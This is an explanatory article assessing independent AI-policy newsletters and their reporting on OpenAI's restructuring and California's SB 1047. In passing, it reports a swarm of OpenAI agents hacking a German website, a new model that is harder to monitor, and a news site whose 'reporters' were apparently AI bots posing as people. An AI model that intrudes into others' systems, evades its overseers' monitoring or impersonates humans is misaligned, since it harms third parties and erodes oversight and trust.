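# Independent AI-policy newsletters and their original reporting on frontier AI companies

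## Which newsletters these are and how they work

Independent AI-policy newsletters are small publications, most of them produced by one person or a handful of people, that cover frontier AI companies and the politics around them. Frontier AI companies, or frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the newsletters summarise the week's news or comment on it. A few also publish original reporting, meaning facts that the reporter gathered first-hand from documents, records, data or interviews. These occasionally publish an exclusive, a story whose central fact no other outlet had published.

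The main examples are Transformer, a six-person newsroom led from London; Obsolete, by the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely; and Model Republic, published by the advocacy group The Midas Project. They differ so much in size and purpose that trusting one is not a good reason to trust the others.

### Transformer

Shakeel Hashim started Transformer as a private weekly summary of AI news. He had been a news editor at The Economist and had left, Talking Biz News reported, to run communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the movement that supplies much of the money for AI safety work. He sent the summary to what he called "hundreds of AI professionals" for about a year, then opened it to everyone in 2024. In his launch post, he described the publication as "unashamedly opinionated" and said he believed AI needed regulation. It launched with four articles, including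 one on Meta's lobbyists and one on safety-minded staff leaving OpenAI.

Transformer stayed close to a one-man weekly for the next year. Hashim was the only credited author of the twelve issues from October 2024 to mid-January 2025 in its *Weekly Briefing* archive. Transformer occasionally ran longer articles between issues. In the summer of 2024, it published one on bot-like accounts praising the United Arab Emirates' AI policy and another on AI companies falling short of promises they had made to the White House.

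The relaunch of September 2025 turned it into a newsroom. Hashim hired a managing editor and a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area, took on features from outside contributors and, as he told readers of Transformer, opened a section for op-eds. By October 2026 the staff page of Transformer listed six people:

| Name | Role | Earlier employers include |
|---|---|---|
| Shakeel Hashim | Editor | The Economist, Protocol, Finimize |
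| Jasper Jackson | Managing editor | Bureau of Investigative Journalism, New Statesman, The Guardian |
| Veronica Irwin | Senior policy reporter | Unchained, Forbes, Protocol, San Francisco Examiner |
| Celia Ford | Reporter | Vox, WIRED |
| Jamie Condliffe | Opinion editor | Sifted, Protocol, The New York Times |
| Oliver Kemp | Head of audience | Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Iliffe Media |

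Half of them worked at Protocol, a technology news site, and none lists a job at an AI company. Ford also has a doctorate in neuroscience, which is useful on a beat where the main source may be a 244-page technical report on a new model. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds AI reporting, published Transformer throughout this growth, but in October 2026 Transformer announced that it was leaving.

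Hashim was speaking for himself when he called for regulation in 2024. Transformer's current statement of its views as a publication is milder and does not mention regulation. The publication says that there is a real chance AI will radically reshape society in the coming decades, that this could bring large-scale risks, and that nobody knows how likely any of it is. Hashim still takes sides on regulation in his signed essays, as the examples below show, so the publication's cautious statement does not mean that its editor is neutral.

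### Obsolete and Model Republic

Lovely describes Obsolete as a publication about the political economy of AI. He has also written on the subject for The New York Times, Nature, Bloomberg, TIME and others, and publishes some of his reporting there instead. Obsolete's archive has twelve posts from the end of October 2025 to the end of September 2026. There are none between 28 October and 15 December, and then none until 9 April, when Lovely posted a preorder notice for his book, also called *Obsolete*. Three of the posts promote or excerpt the book, and two point to his articles in TIME and MIT Technology Review. Much of the rest is argument, though the site has separate headings for original reporting and for OpenAI's restructuring, the subject of Lovely's most sustained work.

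The lack of reporting from Obsolete during those months is not evidence that nothing happened, because Lovely was its only staff member and had a book to finish.

Lovely's most popular post of the period was about OpenAI financial data that leaked exclusively to Ed Zitron in June 2026. Zitron writes a newsletter fiercely critical of the AI industry. Lovely argued in Obsolete that the figures disproved the core claim behind Zitron's case that AI is a bubble. The post got 131 likes, and no other on the list got more than 26. A reader could accept the figures while rejecting either man's interpretation.

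Model Republic's writers are parties to the disputes they cover. The Midas Project campaigns over the conduct of AI companies, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, writes for the newsletter. In the spring of 2026, the general counsel of Encode, another advocacy group, forwarded him an odd interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a news site named Acutus. Johnston (2026) reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that he ran all 94 of the site's articles through a program that detects machine-written text, which flagged 69% as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. He then read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser and found an editing form with a button for generating a story draft, and fields for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask.

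That part of the work is strong, because it rests on material anyone could inspect and the code supports what the detector found. The second half of his headline, about Leading the Future, is weaker. Leading the Future is a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), and its main funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Johnston called it OpenAI's super PAC and wrote that it "appears to be funding" Acutus, hedging because he had no payment record. His evidence was a public relations firm whose president promoted the site and was quoted on it, the firm's client list, and a set of shared talking points. OpenAI says it is not responsible for the super PAC, a position Lovely disputed in a September 2026 post for Obsolete.

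Johnston also told readers that the same political operation had targeted him through an anonymous Twitter account, so he was a reporter, a campaigner and a complainant in the same article. One reader, otherwise impressed, complained in the comments that Model Republic's about page named no author, and said the writer should disclose where the money came from.

### Telling reporting from digest and commentary

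The same email often contains several kinds of writing, which are prone to different errors. A reporter can get a fact wrong. A digest, which summarizes other outlets' news in short items, repeats any errors those outlets made and may add one in the shortening. Commentary can be badly argued even when all its facts are right. Research newsletters and explainers make technical results understandable, as Kai Williams did in the newsletter Understanding AI when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

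Transformer's issue of 29 May 2026, *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, is a fair example. It opens with three headlines, followed by an essay in which Hashim argues that opponents of regulation, by blocking federal law, left states room to pass stricter laws, as Illinois had just done. The essay is commentary, but it includes some reporting, an interview with Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which Hashim notes had backed the Illinois bill. The issue then links to two articles from that week, Hashim's opinion piece on a papal encyclical about AI and Irwin's investigation of campaign donations by Anthropic and OpenAI employees. The rest of the email, by far its longest part, consists of selected quotations and a digest, with dozens of items on policy, lobbying, companies, job moves and research, nearly all based on other people's work.

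Transformer uses "told me" and "as we previously reported" for its own reporting. It credits Politico, Wired and The Information by name for some digest items, but marks many others only with "reportedly", which appears about fifteen times in the issue. For those, the reader has to follow a link to learn which outlet did the reporting and should be credited.

Subscribers can most easily mistake another outlet's story for Transformer's own reporting if they read only the headlines at the top. On 4 September 2026, the first headline announced a "previously unreported" swarm of OpenAI agents that had hacked into a German website. Further down, Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, credited Reuters with finding that story. In the same paragraph, she cited Ford's own reporting that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, was much harder to monitor than earlier ones and had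 employees "deeply concerned".

Some articles are entirely commentary on another outlet's exclusive. Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Three days later, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than a rival bill already before Congress. Readers can check Hashim's judgement by comparing the two bills.

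Commentary also goes out of date, and a correction can't fix that. In the summer of 2025, when two senators agreed a deal on a moratorium on state AI regulation, Hashim remarked that AI safety advocates kept losing every major policy fight. Less than a day later, one of the senators had backed out and the moratorium had failed. Hashim opened that week's issue of Transformer, *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, by admitting that he had slightly embarrassed himself. The admission is to his credit, but the episode is also a reason to treat the essay at the top of a weekly email as a quick opinion.

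By the end of 2026, Transformer's mix of content had become more varied. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) introduced a special series with an exclusive poll on AI and the next presidential election, several reported features, and op-eds by two members of Congress. One of them, Representative Lori Trahan, is the sponsor of a bill that Hashim assessed in the same issue, where he ranked a competing bill as the strongest. Her op-ed evidently earned her no favour, but Transformer does publish politicians whose bills it also judges.

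The digest may be the part of these newsletters least likely to last, because a chatbot can summarise the week's published stories. Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer expects executives, policy professionals and communications staff to begin relying on AI for news analysis. The original reporting is the part worth learning to assess, since a chatbot cannot summarise an interview that nobody has done yet.

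### How the newsletters reach readers

All three use Substack, a company that gives writers a website and a mailing list. Each post appears as a web page and, if the writer chooses, goes to every subscriber by email. Readers can comment on the post or forward it. Writers can charge for subscriptions, and Substack keeps 10% of the sales, according to *The Ankler ditches Substack to fly solo* (Ponsford, 2026). Hashim made everything on Transformer free from the start.

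Since its relaunch, Transformer has by default sent subscribers two emails a week, occasionally three, and published its other articles only on its website, so an inbox doesn't contain everything it publishes. A newsletter's writer can also amend the web page after the email goes out, so the web version is the one to quote.

The only subscriber figures come from the publications and their backers. Transformer had over 11,000 subscribers, with particular growth in Washington, according to an April 2026 job advertisement, and aimed to reach more than 20,000 by the end of the year. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism set a more ambitious goal in a funding pitch, which was to grow from 6,000 subscribers to over 40,000. These numbers are small even for a specialist title. The Ankler, a successful Substack publication about Hollywood, has around 150,000 paying subscribers, according to Ponsford.

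The newsletters instead claim to have influential readers. Hashim said in 2024 that his private summary reached some of the most powerful people in government, academia and non-profits. Lovely writes on Obsolete's about page that the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have shared his work, and that one of his magazine articles circulated among the staff of several US senators and representatives. Both men have an interest in saying so. The op-eds from members of Congress are better evidence, since a politician's office has little reason to write for a publication it thinks nobody in Washington reads.

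### Sourcing terms, replies and corrections

Much of what follows in later sections depends on what a source and a reporter agreed before they talked. Newsrooms define the terms a little differently. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) defines them this way:

- **On the record** is the default. The reporter may quote the source and give the source's name.
- **On background** means that the reporter may quote the words but not name the speaker. The two agree on a description, such as "a former OpenAI employee".
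- **Off the record** means that the reporter may neither quote the source nor use the information, unless the reporter can get it separately from somewhere else.

The reporter and the source must agree to either of the last two before the conversation. If the source asks afterwards, the reporter may agree but doesn't have to. Off-the-record talk can shape a story without appearing in it. For example, a tip may lead the reporter to a public filing, and only the filing appears in print.

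Transformer grants sources anonymity when its editors see good reason, such as fear of retaliation by an employer. Its reporters may not describe a public relations officer as "a source familiar", because readers would then mistake a company's official line for an insider's account. Sources cannot approve on-the-record quotations or see drafts. Reporters may check technical details with them, but will then consider only factual changes.

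Transformer's reporters promise a right of reply, which means that before publishing criticism of a person or company, they put the claims to them, offer them a chance to respond and reflect the response fairly. This protects the subjects of a story and catches errors, because the subjects are usually best placed to spot them. Readers can also check whether an article includes a response. Johnston's Acutus article reports no response from the public relations firm, the super PAC or OpenAI, and no attempt to get one. This doesn't affect his reading of the site's code, but it weakens his account of who paid for the site, which a denial or an explanation could have changed.

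Transformer promises to add a note saying what changed and when for all corrections except trivial ones such as typos. If a significant error went out by email, it also promises to include the correction in a later edition of the newsletter. Readers can check correction notes, companies' replies and the wording of attributions, but they can't check whether an anonymous source had good reason to stay unnamed or how long a company had to respond.

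## Reporting OpenAI's restructuring from letters and legal filings

Lovely's seven-post series in Obsolete, *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring*, covers the company's attempt in 2025 to become independent of the charity that controlled it. Most of the documents he used are now public, so readers can check his account against them.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019, needing more money than donors would give, it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit board's control. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In an example from Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Profit or Purpose*, an investor who put in $10 million with a cap of 100 times could take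 out at most $1 billion. The board used its control in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within days. Investors reportedly began to demand a change. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control and turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside shareholders' interests.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could each block the plan. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of its nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those from elsewhere.

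Lynette Bye wrote about the subject before Lovely did, asking in Transformer on 21 October 2024 whether the plan would pay the nonprofit fairly. Obsolete's labels don't reliably show which posts contain new facts. Lovely's *Original reporting* page lists five of the seven posts, including an explainer based largely on newspapers' scoops, but omits the last, for which he obtained and published the new company's charter.

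### Musk's emails, bid and lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $44 million, sued to stop the restructuring. His suit made years of the founders' private emails public, and Hashim read through them in November 2024 for Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He highlighted a September 2017 email showing that OpenAI's leaders were arguing over who should control it before the for-profit company existed. In it, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also warned Musk against a structure in which he could become a dictator.

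Few people will read a large batch of court exhibits, so this kind of close reading is useful, and it is easy to check. For example, Transformer quotes a 2015 email in which Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and the wording matches that in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the texts. Hearsay needs more care, as in Hashim's report that Holden Karnofsky, then on OpenAI's board, had disliked the move towards profit and might have offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. The evidence was a message from Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, about what Altman had told her. Hashim made this sourcing clear, and wrote "presumably" because Zilis gave only Karnofsky's first name. Lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, though, so emails that help neither side may never become public.

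On 10 February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk and other investors were offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. Lovely explained the bid the same day in Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI for $100 Billion?* He wrote that OpenAI had planned to give the nonprofit about $30 billion to $37.5 billion, crediting The Information and the Financial Times for the figures.

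Lovely added his own estimate of what control was worth. Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company, and he put this premium at 20% to 30% of the company's value in typical cases and 70% at the extreme. At the $300 billion valuation then under discussion, that came to between $60 billion and $210 billion. The upper figure assumes the extreme case, and the typical range gives $60 billion to $90 billion. That is slightly less than Musk was offering but well above OpenAI's reported plan, which supports Lovely's point that the board would now struggle to defend a low price.

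The series' clearest legal mistake came the next month. On 4 March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the restructuring until trial, but offered an early trial on one claim. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision in the Musk vs. OpenAI Lawsuit*, Lovely argued that the ruling was far from the defeat the press had described. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025) had included a similar interpretation by Joseph Grundfest of Stanford a day earlier, and another local analysis, Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025), had also already made the same argument. Lovely added interviews with a former OpenAI employee and Michael Dorff of UCLA's law school, who called the ruling a big win for Musk.

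Lovely explained the judge's hesitation as a matter of standing, a plaintiff's right to bring a claim. He wrote that the judge was essentially saying an injunction would be justified if Musk clearly had standing. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, by a pseudonymous blogger who says they are not a lawyer, quotes the order at length and makes a strong case that Lovely misread it. In a footnote, the judge found Musk's standing sufficient for the purposes of the motion. Her "toss-up" was whether his early emails with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, a binding commitment about how OpenAI would use his gifts. The sympathetic passage that Lovely quoted applied only "if a trust was created".

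Lovely mentioned the trust question but treated it as part of standing. He reasoned that because the attorneys general unquestionably had standing, they had a strong chance of blocking the restructuring. But standing would not have helped them prove that Musk's emails created a trust. They had other grounds, such as OpenAI's charitable purpose, so his conclusion may still have been right, but the ruling supported it less than he thought. He repeated the point about standing in October. The trial never settled whether the restructuring was lawful, because the jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, as PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported.

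### The critics' case in April

By April some critics had moved from debating how much OpenAI should pay for the nonprofit's control to questioning whether any amount would be enough. Twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's case, arguing that OpenAI had used the promise of nonprofit control to recruit them. Lovely covered the brief in Obsolete on 17 April and interviewed Dorff and his UCLA colleague Rose Chan Loui. Dorff could think of no sum that would serve the nonprofit's mission better than control of a leading AI company, and Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position "priceless". A former employee asked, by analogy, what price a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology should have accepted in 1943 for a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project.

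In its answer a month later, OpenAI told California's attorney general that control would be worth little if the company fell behind, because richer rivals with no charitable mission would then build AGI first. Lovely's 17 April post quoted nobody who defended the plan, and OpenAI had not replied to him. In his next post, on 23 April, he used court filings to give OpenAI's main reason, that its existing structure made it harder to attract investment and talent. He also set out the argument that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI before its competitors, which the plan's opponents found unconvincing given the company's recent record.

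In his main original finding, he reported that at least seven of the ten directors whom OpenAI called independent, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. He cited securities filings, news reports and the business database Crunchbase, but named only one of the seven, the board's chair, Bret Taylor. In October he instead named three directors whose businesses were OpenAI customers or stood to benefit from its success, and credited that work to The Midas Project and another watchdog. Both counts may be right, since investing in a customer is different from running one, but only the October list is easy to check, because it names every director.

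Much of the April post's news was available elsewhere. In *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, published in Fortune the same day, Goldman (2025) reported on the advisory commission that Lovely's sources dismissed as "pandering" to California. She also connected the commission to OpenAI's need for support.

Six days later, Lovely covered an open letter called *Not for Private Gain*, in which more than 30 people, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring. The organisers published the 25-page letter that morning, though Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* that he had "obtained" it, which suggests a leak. Goldman (2025), in Fortune's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, and Jones (2025),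 in Semafor's *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI's nonprofit structure change*, reported on it before noon. Booth covered it for TIME in *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In*.

According to the letter, no sale price could compensate the nonprofit. Lovely himself could think of one exception, a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion and the job of lobbying for binding limits on advanced AI.

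### OpenAI's letter to California's attorney general

On 5 May OpenAI partly retreated, announcing after talks with both attorneys general that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. Journalists were sceptical from the start. In *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring*, published in Fortune that evening, Oreskovic (2025) asked whether the nonprofit could exercise any meaningful control. The next day, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described the board as much more tightly under Altman's control than before. Others had therefore already pointed out the weakness of the compromise when Lovely published his exclusive on 17 May, and his contribution was a new document.

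Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* covers a 13-page letter of 15 May to Attorney General Rob Bonta. Two law firms wrote it for OpenAI to rebut a petition from a coalition of California nonprofits. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, forwarded the letter to Lovely and complained that OpenAI was now implying the coalition worked with Musk. Lovely named Aguilar and quoted the complaint, so readers knew that the letter came from one of OpenAI's opponents. A source with a grievance may steer a reporter towards the most damaging parts of even an authentic document, which is a reason to read the whole letter. It is online in full as OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

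OpenAI's lawyers promised that the nonprofit alone would appoint the corporation's directors, that it could remove them at any time for any reason, and that major decisions, including a sale or a change of mission, would require its consent. Lovely reported the power to remove directors and noted that it settled a question Bloomberg had left open. He omitted the consent rights, which appear in the same sentence of the letter and weaken his claim that the nonprofit would shrink from an active manager to a shareholder that could hire and fire.

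The headline on Obsolete's own site was "OpenAI Admitted its Nonprofit Board is About to Have a Lot Less Power". OpenAI's lawyers did not admit this. They wrote that the nonprofit would retain control, and explained that directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the public benefit, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and the interests of shareholders. Lovely inferred the loss of power from that duty. The inference is reasonable, but a reader of the headline would take it for OpenAI's own words. OpenAI had also already made the duty public in its announcement of 5 May, quoted in the forum post *Nonprofit to retain control of OpenAI*, which described a corporation that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission".

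Lovely also misdescribed OpenAI's explanation of why many investors had declined to invest. He wrote that the reason was its "unusual governance structure", but OpenAI's lawyers had said it was that the company could not offer traditional, easily understood equity. The difference matters to the dispute because a need for ordinary shares is a reason to drop the profit caps, but not to weaken the nonprofit's control. Lovely thought the lawyers' passage contradicted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since some investors can offer more money than a company wants even if many others decline. He repeated the governance explanation in October.

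Lovely was more careful about the technology. The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would "enjoy access" to it, which Lovely said "suggests" that it would merely have a licence, much like OpenAI's commercial partners. By writing "suggests", he made clear that this was a guess. Some of his other points are accurate but weak. For example, he took the nearly twenty appearances of Musk's name as a sign that the letter was really a reply to Musk. The count is right, but only five of the mentions are in the main text. The rest are in footnotes, mostly as part of case names, headlines and web addresses.

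Writing about the petition, OpenAI's lawyers called it a misconception that the company proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. Lovely pointed out that this had been the publicly understood plan when the coalition wrote in April. The Delaware Department of Justice later described the first plan the same way.

OpenAI's lawyers also wrote in their letter that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had backed Altman's return in 2023 for the money. A former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting Altman told Lovely that this was a lie, because employees were then in the middle of a share sale and had millions of dollars at stake. This account is enough to refute "zero support", but it can't establish what hundreds of colleagues wanted. The same person said many had signed because they feared the company would otherwise collapse.

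The best part of the article is Lovely's explanation of how the mission would lose legal force. OpenAI's for-profit arm was then a limited liability company, and its operating agreement put the mission above any obligation to make a profit. The nonprofit's board controlled it directly and had a duty to the mission that the attorneys general could enforce. After the change, the directors running the business would have a duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit could replace them, but their replacements would have the same duty. If they neglected the mission, enforcement would fall largely to shareholders, who might be profiting from the neglect.

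Lovely added that legal scholars could find no case in which a court had held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing its mission. That shows the duty is untested, but not necessarily unenforceable. The nonprofit would also be a large shareholder, and the attorneys general would still supervise it, so the public would keep an indirect means of enforcement.

Tyler Whitmer, a main author of *Not for Private Gain*, was the only outside lawyer Lovely quoted on the letter. Whitmer was glad that the nonprofit could hire and fire directors, but he called this "a far cry" from direct control and argued that enforcement would pass from public servants to self-interested shareholders. His group had just published an analysis that found five of the nonprofit's six safeguards still at risk and the sixth, the profit caps, certain to be removed. Whitmer knew the subject well, but he was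 campaigning against the plan. Dorff or Chan Loui, both of whom Lovely had interviewed a month before, would have been a more independent judge of the letter.

OpenAI did not reply to Lovely's request for comment, but it had little time, since he published on a Saturday, when the letter was two days old. The letter made OpenAI's case, but Lovely gave more space to its attacks on Musk than to its reasons. The lawyers argued that donations could never pay for frontier AI, when Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. OpenAI's latest investors had made their money conditional on a new structure. The lawyers cited the precedent of Mozilla, a nonprofit foundation that controls the company behind the Firefox browser.

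### The October terms and the four predictions

Both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in late October, on conditions. The main ones are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI:

- **Safety:** on safety and security, the new corporation's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.
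- **Control:** the nonprofit appoints and removes the directors. The corporation needs its written approval to change the mission or sell the company.
- **Notice:** the nonprofit must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of mission or control.
- **Technology:** the corporation must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. If they disagree about what the nonprofit needs, its board decides.

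The last condition gives the nonprofit considerably more than the commercial partner's licence Lovely had expected. The first is an exception to the balancing duty he had warned about in May, which suggests he had identified a real weakness, though neither office's documents link the exception to his article. That same week in May, Whitmer's group had publicly proposed a broader version, which would have guaranteed in the corporation's charter that the mission came before profit.

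Lovely covered the settlement in Obsolete on 28 October and posted the charter. He called the result a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the profit caps. Its main weakness, he explained, was that the two boards had the same members except for one, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be overseeing themselves. He again left out the nonprofit's power to approve major decisions. The settlement was national news that day, and CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) also reported that critics saw holes in it.

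In the same post, Lovely scored the forecasts he had made in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, published the day OpenAI retreated. The last column compares those forecasts with the terms.

| Prediction, 5 May 2025 | Position on 28 October 2025 | Lovely's score | Score against the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profit caps will go | Ordinary stock without caps | True | True |
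| OpenAI won't have to repay investors $26.6 billion, because they accepted the plan in return for the end of the caps | SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion | True | Outcome right so far, reason unproven |
| The company will compensate the nonprofit with tens of billions of dollars | A 26% stake worth $130 billion, and more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold in 15 years | False | Nearly right |
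| The nonprofit will spend the money largely on OpenAI services for nonprofits and governments | A $50 million fund for nonprofits and a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience | To be decided | Open |

The first prediction was easy because Altman had announced the same day that OpenAI was moving to a normal capital structure. The second covers both an outcome and a motive. SoftBank's approval shows that one large investor was satisfied, but it doesn't show what SoftBank had agreed to in exchange.

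Lovely was too hard on himself over the third. A reader objected that the stake had outgrown "tens of billions" only because OpenAI's valuation had risen sharply, and said the stake had earlier been worth about $42 billion. That figure uses the October 2024 valuation. At the May 2025 valuation of $300 billion, a 26% stake was worth $78 billion, which is still tens of billions. On the fourth, the nonprofit can now get OpenAI's technology free for its own work, so it has less need to buy any, though it could still buy services for others.

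The May exclusive was about the board's power. None of the predictions covered it, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of whether Lovely had judged the board's power correctly.

Lovely also wrote in October, as though it were settled law, that the attorneys general should have allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI showed that the new structure served the mission better than the existing one. Legal experts he had interviewed over the year held this view. The two attorneys general decided otherwise, after a review for which Delaware hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser. Lovely attributed their decision to politics. He may be right, but he had no inside account of how either office decided.

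In May 2026, the coalition behind the original petition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) press release.

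## Reporting the fights over SB 1047 and later state AI laws

Bills are public, unlike the OpenAI letter that someone had to forward to Lovely. A reporter can check a lobbyist's description of a bill against its text, and readers can repeat the check. Hashim and Lovely did this with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, and caught its opponents making false claims. They also made mistakes, partly because the text kept changing and partly because they trusted the bill's author to tell them what it meant.

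State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to developers of "covered models", chiefly those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The most advanced models then had used roughly a tenth as many operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The version the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required these developers to publish a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. They also had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could sue developers that did not comply.

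On 10 July 2024, Transformer reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator had joined several trade groups in trying to stop the bill. Such reports are easy to check. The Assembly committee had already listed three trade groups among the opponents, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024) quoted letters against the bill from Meta and Google. Companies can also oppose a bill through trade groups without saying so themselves. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), published in The Nation, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, one of the groups on the committee's list. But Anthropic was offering to support the bill if Wiener amended it, so membership alone doesn't establish a company's position.

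In September, with the bill on Governor Gavin Newsom's desk, Transformer published *Lies and deception* (Hashim and Lovely, 2024), which accused Andreessen Horowitz of "misleading claims and outright lies". It singled out the firm's claims that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be dangerous and that a shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. It also attacked Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail.

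Readers can judge any of these claims only if they know which version of the bill the speaker was describing. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions, and all three disputed provisions changed over the course of them.

| Version | What developers had to provide | What they had to be able to shut down | Penalty of perjury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | Reasonable assurance | The model and its copies, on machines that the developer or a computing-cluster operator controlled | Yes, with an allowance for some good-faith errors |
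| Late June to mid-August | Reasonable assurance | Any covered model, and any copies or modified versions that the developer controlled | Yes |
| Final, end of August | Reasonable care | Only models, copies and modified versions that the developer controlled | No |

### Proof and reasonable assurance

The first claim comes from *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an edited podcast interview that Andreessen Horowitz posted on 19 June. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, said developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the dangerous purposes listed in the bill. He called this an impossible standard.

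The 5 June text of SB 1047 asked for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". Hashim and Lovely quoted that definition, which is enough to show that the bill did not demand certainty. They could also have pointed out that the same text let a developer go ahead with a model that had a hazardous capability, provided there was reasonable assurance that its safeguards would prevent critical harm.

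Wiener wrote to both firms on 1 July to correct several of their claims, but his letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), does not directly address this one. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had changed its argument by the time it answered him on 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, quoted the definition and complained, fairly, that it was vague because it stated only what reasonable assurance was not. Two weeks later Wiener changed the phrase to "reasonable care". Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes this as the most common standard in existing liability law in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

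Hashim and Lovely, however, were wrong to write that the bill "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance. An earlier draft exempted developers from most of the duties only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. That requirement is closer to what Midha described, but legislators had dropped it before he spoke, so his claim was still false.

### The shutdown rule and open-source AI

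Hashim and Lovely wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had argued that requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would amount to a ban on open-source releases, because developers can't switch off copies that other people run on their own machines. They did not quote the firm making this argument. In the June interview, Midha said that legal risk would crush open-source research but did not mention the shutdown rule. In its August letter, the firm attacked the shutdown rule on other grounds, and its complaints about open source concerned a planned advisory committee.

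Wiener answered in July that the rule covered only models within the developer's control. He wrote that "we believe" the bill had never required anything else, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". Hashim and Lovely started their quotation just after "we believe", which presented Wiener's opinion of his own bill as fact.

The amended text was not entirely clear. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that "controlled by a developer" applied only to the derivatives, and the European Audiovisual Observatory gave the same definition in its summary of the bill. The 5 June version had limited the whole duty to machines controlled by the developer or a cluster operator, so the gap came from an amendment meant to reassure open-source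 developers. Legislators later closed it by changing the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

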